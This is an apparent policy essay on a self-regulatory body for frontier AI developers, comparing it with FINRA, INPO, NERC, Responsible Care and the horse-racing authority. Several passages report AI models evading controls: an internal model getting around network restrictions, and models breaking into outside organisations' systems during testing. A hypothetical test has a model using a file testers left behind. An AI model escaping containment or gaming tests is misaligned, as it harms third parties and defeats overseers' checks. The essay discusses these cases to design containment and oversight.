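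Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's full reasoning. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under an AI SRO, the developer could ask for redactions, but the supervisor should decide which ones to allow.

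### Models that never reach the market

Hassabis's compulsory test would apply only to models that developers want to deploy in the US market, so it would miss internal models like the one that got around OpenAI's network restrictions. Someone could steal such a model, or the model could do damage through the company's own systems.

Internal models also affect the models that come after them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that when developers use their best systems to speed up AI research, outsiders can't examine the decisions that determine what reaches the public and how soon. It also finds that current rules don't clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment. A company could call a model a research project while hundreds of its engineers used it every day.

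*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, so a regulator might apply some existing wording to internal models. A statute for an AI SRO should not depend on that reading, particularly if Congress adopts Hassabis's phrase about the US market. The statute could instead require notice when a model first gets access to the company's code or networks, or when more than a set number of employees start using the model.

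A 30-day wait before any internal use would be impractical, because developers produce many versions of a model during training and need to use them to find their faults. The developer could run most of the internal tests that Thomas wants, if the SRO repeated a sample of them. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a milder proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. That would give the government a better view of internal use without slowing it down, but it would depend on the companies' honesty.

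An SRO could check what developers report against records of their computing use, which Brundage and colleagues propose opening to auditors. If a developer can explain only 80% of its computing use, the rest may have gone to a large training run it hasn't disclosed, or its bookkeeping may be poor. The SRO could then ask about the unexplained 20%.

### Keeping the models and the tests secure

An AI SRO with early access to every developer's models would be a target for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expect it to become one of the most valuable targets in the world. They add that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. The test results could also help an attacker, because they would show what each model can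 do and how to get past its refusals.

The SRO could reduce the danger by leaving the weights with the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe precautions that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a log of everything an inspector opens. But if the weights stay with the developer, the held-out tests have to run on the developer's machines. Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer, could in principle keep the weights hidden from the SRO and the test questions hidden from the developer, but they are still cumbersome for such large models.

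Neither the developer's site nor the SRO's own facility is completely safe, since at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. The SRO could do ordinary testing at the developer's site and bring a model into its own facility only for the most sensitive held-out tests, deleting its copy afterwards. Walker says that Google's proposed body would complement the government's classified testing rather than replace it. The national laboratories could therefore keep running the tests that involve secret information about weapons.

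Models can also get out of a test on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, and PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations never noticed. The best-known case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and Anthropic have large security teams and know their own models well. A new SRO that ran hacking tests on every leading model would take on the same risk many times a year, with less experience.

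ExecutiveGov summarises ten voluntary practices for such incidents that NIST and two federal security agencies published in October 2026. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government, and confirming that the containment works before the agents resume. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, drew on its experience of secure testing to help write them.

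These practices should be compulsory for an AI SRO. It should run hacking tests only on networks it controls, after someone from outside the testing team has checked that there is no route to the internet. Staff would have to watch the tests as they ran and have the power to stop them. They would also need complete records of what the model did, because the SRO can't rely on victims to notice a break-in. The results may be less accurate, because a sealed network is less realistic than the internet and a model may recognise it more easily, but the added safety justifies this for hacking tests.

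Congress would also need to decide who pays if a test harms an outsider. Suppose a model being tested on the developer's computers, under the SRO's instructions, breaks into a hospital's network. The developer and the SRO could dispute whether the design of the test or the developer's network was to blame. Federal courts have given SROs such as FINRA immunity from private lawsuits over their regulatory work. If a court extended that immunity to AI testing, the hospital could not recover its losses from the SRO.

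Testers need some legal protection, or few would take the job. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, provided the protection leaves no gap in liability. One way to avoid a gap is to shield individual testers but require whoever controls the network to compensate the victim, whether or not anyone was careless. The SRO could insure itself against such claims and include the premium in its levy. Insurers would then want to inspect its containment too.

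## Inspection, penalties and appeals

Most FINRA disciplinary cases start with an inspection, a tip or an alert from its market surveillance. Thomas expects an AI SRO to work similarly, with inspectors finding most problems and formal hearings remaining rare.

### From an inspection to a federal court

FINRA inspects its members on a cycle that depends on how risky it thinks each firm is. In 2009 it inspected firms every one, two or four years. It has since extended the four-year interval to six years for some firms, according to Ascent's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026), a compliance company's blog post. FINRA also makes narrower, unscheduled inspections. The triggers include investor complaints, whistleblower tips, the dismissal of a broker for misconduct and referrals from other regulators, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

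Inspectors deal with small faults informally, often by sending a letter of caution. They refer serious ones to enforcement staff, who can demand documents and testimony. FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026) describes the current process. Staff offer the firm a meeting at the start and another once they have gathered the facts, and they update the firm at least every 90 days. If they intend to recommend charges, they send the firm a "Wells notice" and give it 30 days to argue against them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-17* lists another safeguard, an Office of Disciplinary Affairs independent of the enforcement staff.

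Most cases end in a settlement. In November 2025, for example, SG Americas Securities accepted a censure and a $90,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings (FINRA, 2026).

A firm that won't settle gets a hearing before a three-person panel. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, a FINRA employee chairs the panel and the other two members come mainly from the industry. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee. After that, the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

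A firm has 25 days to appeal to the Council, 30 days to appeal to the SEC and 60 days to go to court, but these deadlines don't limit how long each body takes to decide. Ten years after opening its case against Frank Black, FINRA (2025) still listed him and his firm among those it had fined. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a fine, but not a bar on an individual.

### How much FINRA enforces

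FINRA carried out 970 routine inspections in 2025, about three for every ten member firms. It also worked on more than 6,500 unscheduled inspections and investigations, some of which were unfinished at the end of the year. It referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 | about 625 |
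| Fines and repaid profits | $97.9m | $64.4m | $103.2m | $75.6m | $77.6m |
| Restitution to customers | $47.0m | $26.2m | $7.5m | $24.0m | $17.1m |
| Individuals suspended | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Individuals barred | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The figures up to 2024 come from FINRA's key statistics. The number of actions in 2025 is estimated from the 14.4% fall that Ascent reports. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counts cases differently and found a steeper fall, from 552 to 431, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose only because of a single $26 million penalty against the brokerage Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

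Enforcement was much heavier before the financial crisis. FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and barred 433 individuals a year from 2004 to 2008. FINRA has lost about a third of its members since then, but that explains only part of the drop. The rest could come from better conduct, weaker enforcement or a choice to concentrate on serious cases. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wants staff to aim for the right outcome in each case instead of a high number of cases, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with little to judge FINRA by.

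Executives at small brokerages say FINRA targets firms like theirs because they lack the money to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Most members of an AI SRO could afford to fight back, so the SRO would need enough money for long cases.

### What pushes FINRA to act

FINRA has a legal duty to enforce securities law and its own rules against its members. If it neglects that duty, the SEC can sanction it, as it did in 1996 when it censured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, over Nasdaq pricing. The SEC can also bring its own case against a firm that FINRA has let off. Some SEC inspectors review individual FINRA inspections, often after SEC staff have visited a brokerage and found something FINRA missed.

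Congress requires its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. In 2021 the GAO criticised the SEC for measuring tasks, such as holding meetings, instead of results, and for having no written policy on which findings to follow up, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*. The SEC made the recommended changes the following year.

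GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) covers the 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes that the SEC began in the fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The inspections dealt with eight of the ten subjects Congress had listed, including conflicts of interest, and the SEC covered the other two in separate reviews. The SEC reported that it had met its new performance goals, except for one it couldn't assess. It couldn't tell whether FINRA fixed serious problems on time because it had recorded no problem in 2023 serious enough to count.

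This could mean that FINRA was doing well or that the SEC's threshold for a serious problem was too high. The public can't tell which, because the SEC had the auditors remove its specific findings and details of its targets from the published version. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* describes these reviews as perhaps the only regular independent check on how the SEC supervises FINRA.

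### The Stanford fraud

FINRA's two best-known failures came to light within months of each other. In one, Allen Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings) from his Caribbean bank, and the returns were fraudulent. Investors had about $7.2 billion in the scheme when the SEC shut it down in February 2009.

FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out what had gone wrong. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that at least five sources had given the NASD credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. In the strongest, a five-page letter, the SEC's Fort Worth office explained why the bank's stated investments couldn't have produced such steady returns.

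The NASD's Dallas office cut short the investigation that followed because staff doubted that the certificates were legally securities. They could have acted under a general rule on ethical conduct, which the SEC had already let the NASD use to discipline a member firm's employee for misusing a co-worker's credit card. The office did charge the Stanford firm with misleading advertising and fined it $10,000. The firm's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in late 2004, and most of the money was invested after that.

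Senior managers in Washington didn't see the SEC's letter until December 2008. FINRA also had no central database of complaints, so nobody on its staff ever knew about all the warnings.

### The Madoff fraud

FINRA's inspectors had much less evidence to work with at Bernard Madoff's firm, which ran a genuine trading business on two floors of a Manhattan building and a fraudulent investment business on the floor below. Investors lost an estimated $64 billion, including fictitious profits.

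One experienced inspector visited in early 2007 and spent 78.5 hours on the case. The firm told him it had no customers, gave him bank statements only for the trading business, and didn't show him the third floor. He found that it had understated its capital of more than $543 million by $7,201.68, and that it had reported some bond trades late or wrongly. FINRA sent the firm a letter of caution.

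Bowsher and colleagues identified several clues that inspectors could have followed:

- Madoff's firm had registered with the SEC as an investment adviser four months earlier and declared $17 billion in client money. FINRA ran that database for the SEC, but hardly any of its inspectors had access to it.
- The firm had begun to report income from commissions, which was odd for a business without customers. It made up 23% of revenue in the quarter the inspector reviewed, and FINRA's software flagged a new source of income only above 25%.
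- A cheque for $524,611.03 went to Cohmad, a small brokerage that found investors for Madoff. A different team inspected Cohmad and knew of the link, but didn't ask for documents to support the payments.

FINRA thought both firms were low-risk. It moved Cohmad to a four-year cycle, so it didn't give the firm a routine inspection in 2008. The recent move to a six-year cycle for some firms relies on the same kind of judgement about which firms are low-risk.

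The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, although it had received complaints that he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with new investors' money. It didn't tell FINRA about the complaints. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that its inspectors never obtained independent data on Madoff's trades, which would probably have exposed the fraud. A supervisor that relies on the same documents as the SRO is likely to miss the same problems.

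### Reforms and repeat offenders

Richard Ketchum, then FINRA's chief executive, accepted that its inspections had shortcomings and promised a more comprehensive response to fraud (Ketchum, *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*). FINRA opened a whistleblower office with senior staff, created a fraud unit and trained inspectors to look for fraud. Bowsher and colleagues also wanted inspectors to check firms' figures against outside sources such as banks, and FINRA to regulate investment advisers. Regulating advisers required an Act of Congress, and a bill to allow it stalled in 2012.

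*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" found that about half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. Of those, 44% had another job in the industry within a year, often at firms where more of the staff had records of misconduct. FINRA's restricted-firm rule is aimed at this pattern. The study may overstate misconduct because it counts some customer disputes that firms settled without proof of wrongdoing, but it also misses misconduct that customers never noticed.

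FINRA's latest reforms mostly help the firms it investigates. In 2025 it hired Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement. They based *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026) on interviews and their own judgement, and did not analyse past cases. They propose letting firms challenge demands for information and setting a time limit of about five years on most cases linked to federal securities law. A lawyer quoted in The Daily Upside's *New FINRA Report Aims at Making Enforcement a Little Less Painful* says FINRA has sometimes gone back ten years.

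They also want FINRA's official penalty ranges to guide settlements. Large firms often settle for far more than the top of the range, according to WilmerHale's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review* (2026). FINRA's former head of enforcement has complained that some big firms would rather pay fines than comply. Both can be true, because a fine many times the recommended amount can still cost a large bank less than changing how it works.

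### Inspecting a frontier developer

Thomas wants inspectors to cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The Madoff case suggests that inspectors should be able to check each kind of record without relying on the developer.

| Records | What inspectors would look for | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training runs the developer hasn't declared; dangerous data it claimed to have removed | Cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use |
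| Security | Too many people able to copy the weights; unexplained downloads | An attempted break-in by the SRO's own specialists |
| Deployment | Safeguards weakened after testing; internal models with wide access | Requests sent through ordinary customer accounts |

With only five members, an AI SRO could inspect each of them several times a year and wouldn't need to guess which were low-risk. It could also keep inspectors on site permanently. Moving each inspector to a different developer every two years or so would make it harder for them to grow too friendly with the people they inspect.

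Inspectors would still miss things that employees know. FINRA received about 15,000 complaints from investors in 2025, many of them from people who had lost money. The public rarely notices when a developer skips a safety test, so an AI SRO would depend more on insiders. The law should protect employees who report a problem to the SRO or the supervisor, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The Stanford case shows why every report should go into one database, and why a local team shouldn't be able to close a serious one on its own.

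Thomas's proposal to license safety officers would give an AI SRO a penalty it could use often. An officer who signed a false test report could lose their licence and, with it, the right to approve tests at any developer. FINRA, for comparison, barred 187 people in 2025 but expelled only one firm.

The research on advisers suggests two weaknesses in this plan. A developer might hire the officer for an unlicensed job with similar influence, as brokerages rehire advisers with records of misconduct. The officer might also take the blame for a decision the chief executive forced through. Requiring the chief executive to sign the report too would make it harder to shift the blame.

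### A ladder of penalties

Thomas would let the SRO impose the lighter penalties and leave the heaviest to the supervisor. The first three steps below are close to his examples or to FINRA's practice, and the rest fill in his outline.

| Breach | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records | Warning and a deadline to correct them | SRO |
| A test score close to the limit | Extra tests | SRO |
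| A repeated breach | Stricter monitoring | SRO |
| A false test report | Loss of the officer's licence | SRO, with review by the supervisor |
| Release without the required tests | Substantial fine | Supervisor |
| A dangerous model already on sale | Suspension | Supervisor |

In his April article, Thomas wanted the SRO to suspend models and impose fines. By July he wanted the supervisor to handle major cases, partly because courts might object to a private body having sole power to enforce the rules. He also expects the two bodies to divide the work naturally, since the supervisor will have too little money and staff to pursue minor breaches. Letting the supervisor act by itself would also give the SRO a reason to act first.

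The Cato Institute goes further and would let the SRO impose sanctions only if a government agency promptly reviews them before they take effect. Otherwise, the agency would keep all sanctioning power. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer also wants serious sanctions to wait for federal review. These limits would make the SRO's warnings depend on the supervisor's willingness to act on them. A supervisor under political pressure could quietly drop a case against a favoured company. Congress could require the supervisor to answer each of the SRO's recommendations within 30 days and publish its reasons.

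A fine has to be large to deter a frontier developer. If a company earns an extra $300 million by releasing a model before its tests are complete, and has a 50% chance of being caught, it can expect to profit unless the fine exceeds $600 million. That is about eight times the total fines FINRA imposed on the brokerage industry in 2025.

Suspending a model would be a heavier penalty, but it would also harm customers who had built products on it. The supervisor could often order something narrower, such as switching off the model's access to the web or moving customers back to an older version.

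### A disputed test close to release

None of the proposals explains what happens if a developer disputes a failed test shortly before release. The dates in this example are illustrative, but the order of appeals follows Thomas's plan.

A developer submits a model on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 July. On 18 June the SRO reports that the model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks, or 24%. The approved method requires extra safeguards for scores above 20%. The developer replies that in three of those tasks the model found the answer in a file the testers had left behind. Without those three, its score would be 18%.

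| Dates | Stage | Who decides | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–23 June | Rerun of the three tasks without the file | A second team of testers | The developer uses it only for testing and repairs |
| 24–26 June | Settlement talks | Enforcement staff and the developer | No change |
| 27 June–3 July | Hearing | A panel of three with no ties to any developer | On 30 June the supervisor orders a temporary hold or allows a limited release |
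| 4–8 July | First appeal | The public governors on the SRO's board | The hold or limited release continues |
| 9–18 July | Second appeal | The supervisor, looking at the evidence afresh | The supervisor clears the model or orders safeguards |
| From 19 July | Lawsuit | A federal appeals court | The supervisor's order stands unless the court suspends it |

If the model solves none or one of the three tasks in the rerun, its score is 20% or less and it passes. If it solves two or three, it still fails. The second team must allow the model the same number of attempts as the first did.

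The panel differs from FINRA's, where two of the three members usually have industry backgrounds. With only five developers, nearly anyone from the industry would work for either the company in the dispute or a rival that would gain from the delay. For the same reason, only the public governors should hear the first appeal.

The supervisor has to make the decision on 30 June because a private body probably couldn't keep a model off the market by itself. A limited release would follow the Cato Institute's suggestion of temporary safeguards during an appeal. The developer might offer the model only to vetted customers and block requests related to hacking. An open-weight model would have to wait, since nobody could recall it if the developer lost the appeal.

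If the developer wins its second appeal, it will have lost about 18 days. That is very quick by FINRA's standards, but rivals may have released their own models by then. The developer therefore has a strong reason to settle by 26 June and add the safeguards, even if it believes the test was wrong. The SRO should publish the terms of such settlements so that other developers can see whether the SRO is using deadlines to win concessions it couldn't win at a hearing.

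If testers found the same ability after release, the delay would favour the developer, because the model would normally stay on sale during the appeals. If the supervisor thought customers could do serious harm in the meantime, it would need to issue an emergency order.

### Whether rivals would demand enforcement

Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against one another, but a few companies that break the same rule may prefer that nobody enforces it.

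Whether a developer gains by reporting a rival's fault depends on whether the rival can report one in return. Reporting a fault that delays the rival's model by a month might gain the developer $40 million in sales. If the rival then reports a fault in the developer's next model, at a cost of $100 million, the developer ends up $60 million worse off than if it had said nothing. If the developer had complied fully, the rival would have nothing to report and the developer could keep the $40 million.

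Developers are therefore most likely to demand enforcement of rules they already follow. A company that keeps its weights private would report a competitor for publishing weights too early. But if all five developers let staff use new models before the required internal tests, none of them would want an inspector to investigate. The NASD's leniency towards the big Nasdaq dealers before 1996 fits this pattern.

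A regulator may fail to act even when a determined rival repeatedly reports wrongdoing. Harry Markopolos, whose employer wanted to compete with Madoff, began sending the SEC detailed complaints in 2000, more than eight years before Madoff's fraud collapsed.

An AI SRO could make retaliation harder by keeping the source of each complaint secret, though with five members the accused company might guess who complained. Random inspections would help more, because no developer would have to accuse another. The supervisor could repeat some of those inspections, particularly on rules that no member complains about. Congress could also order its auditors to publish how many serious failures the supervisor found, with only the technical details removed.

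## What industry-run oversight achieved in other fields

FINRA's record is a limited guide to how well an AI SRO would work, because brokers' mistakes rarely cause deaths. Five industries with more dangerous products have also helped to regulate themselves. Their arrangements differ in how far the law compels firms to take part, who sees the results, and what the government can do when the industry fails.

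| Industry | Who does the checking | Must firms take part? | Who sees the results? | Government backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Not by law, but every US operator does | Members, their insurer and, in part, the federal regulator | A separate regulator can close plants |
| Electricity grid | NERC | Yes, since 2007 | The public sees most penalties, but not those for weak cyber security | FERC approves standards and reviews penalties |
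| Chemicals | Responsible Care, a trade association's code | Only to stay in the association | At first, only the association | None behind the code itself |
| Horse racing | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | Yes, where courts and state law allow | The public sees death rates | The FTC approves the rules |
| Aviation | Boeing engineers acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Every new aircraft needs approval, but the FAA chooses what to delegate | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA can take back any decision |

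### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 turned much of the public against nuclear power. A presidential commission urged operators to police themselves as well as obey stricter federal rules, and that December they founded INPO. No government agency supervises it, as Thomas notes, so it isn't an SRO under the strict definition.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections as of 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took a team of about 20 people five to six weeks, including two at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection only.

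INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, about 40% of the total. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together, covers damage to their plants. It could see the grades and charged more for plants with poor ones. No operator had left INPO. One that did would have had to show that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

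INPO has no legal power over operators, so its criticism has more effect when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, is ready to act. From December 1984, INPO reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, but the plant kept running until the NRC closed it in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several executives lost their jobs.

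Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, presents this system as a surprising success. By his account, each operator had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island, but afterwards operators realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all.

Nuclear plants improved. Industry slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, compare a typical plant in the 1980s with one in about 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth, and output rose from 63% to 91% of the maximum possible. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives nearly the same figures, with output at 92%, but describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

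These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own oversight at the same time. *Learning by Accident?*, by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, estimates that the risk of a running reactor stopping unexpectedly fell substantially after safety efforts led by the NRC. INPO was also getting started in those years, so the timing doesn't rule out a large effect from its work.

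Operators also had a financial reason to improve, because much of what prevents accidents at a nuclear plant, such as good maintenance, also keeps it running. A 1,000-megawatt plant that raises its output from 63% to 91% of the maximum generates about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $74 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. An AI developer gets no similar reward for finding out that its model can help make a pathogen.

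INPO's work replaced some federal inspections. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that the NRC sent special teams to examine management at ten plants in 1981, then cut this to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar but more comprehensive work. By 1991, however, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

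The public learned less about safety problems because of this arrangement. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a warning because INPO had already alerted operators privately. One case concerned faulty relief valves at three plants. INPO argued that operators would be less candid if it published its reports, which is plausible, but GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own warnings anyway. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that Public Citizen, a campaign group, later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The group concluded that, in all eight areas it examined, the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised.

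The system has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking water had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a layer a quarter of an inch thick. The corrosion had built up for years without INPO or the NRC catching it. Lochbaum (2017) says managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

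No American plant has had an accident as bad as Three Mile Island since INPO began, a period covering roughly 4,500 years of reactor operation, counting each reactor separately. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per 1,500 years of operation, or about one every 16 years with 94 reactors. The fall in emergency shutdowns is therefore better evidence of improvement than the absence of such an accident.

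INPO achieved this with a board made up mainly of industry chief executives. This is some evidence that an industry-run body can be strict without public governors, but INPO's members also faced a regulator that could close their plants.

### The electricity grid

Google lists NERC first among the precedents for its proposed AI regulator. NERC is the best example of a voluntary body whose standards became compulsory. It began in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. Utilities agreed on standards for running the grid, but at first NERC couldn't fine a company that ignored them.

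On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. The company's control-room alarms had stopped working, so its staff didn't realise what was happening. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, and they recommended making the standards binding.

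The Energy Policy Act of 2005 led to mandatory standards for power companies. From June 2007, companies had to follow 83 standards or risk fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write a new standard but can't write one itself. The two bodies have since imposed some large penalties, including $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay over a 2008 blackout.

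In September 2011, a technician's mistake in Arizona started a blackout that affected 2.7 million customers and exposed a conflict of interest. The organisation that enforced NERC's standards in the western states also ran a control centre whose staff should have spotted the danger. The organisation later agreed to a $16 million settlement, and the industry moved the control centre to a separate company.

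Binding standards probably made the grid more reliable, although the evidence is limited. Overgrown trees haven't caused another blackout on the scale of 2003. Automatic devices that disconnect faulty equipment also fail less often, with about 7% of their operations going wrong by 2019, compared with about 10% in 2014. But the standards applied to nearly the whole country at once, so there is no good comparison group. Ordinary power-cut statistics don't help much either, because most cuts start on local lines that NERC doesn't regulate.

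NERC's worst failure concerned cold weather. In February 2011, power stations in Texas froze, and grid operators had to cut off customers. Federal and NERC investigators recommended better protection against the cold, but NERC issued voluntary guidelines instead of a binding standard. In February 2021, 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states failed or lost output in another freeze. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 died.

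Investigators found that 81% of the failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the equipment was supposed to withstand. The first binding standards for cold weather took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the first freeze. The standards don't cover the gas wells and pipelines that supply many power stations, because NERC has no authority over them.

An AI SRO could make the same mistake if it wrote binding rules for known dangers and issued only guidance on newer ones. It could also have trouble publishing its penalties. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million fine for 127 violations of its security standards but withheld the company's name to avoid helping hackers. Reporters soon identified it as Duke Energy. FERC and NERC have since stopped publishing details of such cases, so outsiders can no longer judge how well NERC enforces its cyber rules.

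### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies found that the American public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the main chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, an environmental code, in the United States and required all its members to adopt it. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds that trade associations impose them on their members only in industries that the public distrusts.

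The programme recommended over 100 practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much and where, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, which had not expelled any company for poor performance by the time researchers first studied the programme's effects.

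King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted the emissions that factories had to report to the government by the toxicity of each chemical. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type of production, so a factory counted as dirty only if it polluted more than similar ones.

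Companies that joined were already dirtier than comparable non-members. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations they were slower. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because it disappeared when they allowed for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse.

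The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the comparison with non-members showed that the improvement had causes other than Responsible Care. If the trade association had published only its members' emissions before and after 1989, the programme would have looked like a great success.

A later study of 3,278 factories owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 accounted more directly for the tendency of dirty companies to join. It predicted membership partly from factors that should not affect a factory's own pollution, such as the characteristics of other factories with the same owner. The study estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar factories outside the programme. This estimate is reliable only if those factors affected pollution only through membership, which researchers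 can't fully test.

A possible explanation is that membership protected companies from criticism. King and Lenox describe a "smoke screen", in which a shared code makes good and bad companies look alike, so a polluter could point to the code instead of changing its practices.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. A similar analysis for the same period estimated that membership cut accidents at chemical plants by about 69%. Explosions destroy a company's own equipment and make the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people and attracts less attention. If the same pattern held for AI, developers would cooperate better on preventing faults that damage their own business than on preventing harm to outsiders.

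The industry eventually tightened the code. When the findings on pollution received press attention in 2002, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association went on to require independent certification of members' management systems. King credits his research with Lenox with a direct part in the reform, citing a government report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

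There is much less good evidence on what certification achieved. Members' emissions have fallen further since it began, but they also fell in the 1990s, when the programme made no measurable contribution. Certifiers mainly check whether a company has a sound system for managing pollution, not whether it pollutes less. Google proposes similar procedural audits as a first step for AI.

The trade association also lobbied for the companies whose conduct it was supposed to improve. The oil spill commission found the same conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote drilling standards while opposing stricter federal rules. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission wanted the oil industry to have a safety body entirely separate from its lobbyists, and Congress should ask the same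 of an AI SRO.

### Horse racing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority took charge of safety at racetracks in July 2022 and of drug testing in May 2023. It accredits tracks, requires vets to examine horses before races, limits medication and can suspend trainers. Some tracks, including those in Texas, have stayed outside it because of lawsuits and state laws, so researchers have a comparison group, which they lack for NERC and INPO.

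| Deaths per 1,000 race starts | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks under the Authority | 1.23 | 0.90 | −27% |
| Other tracks | 1.63 | 1.76 | +8% |

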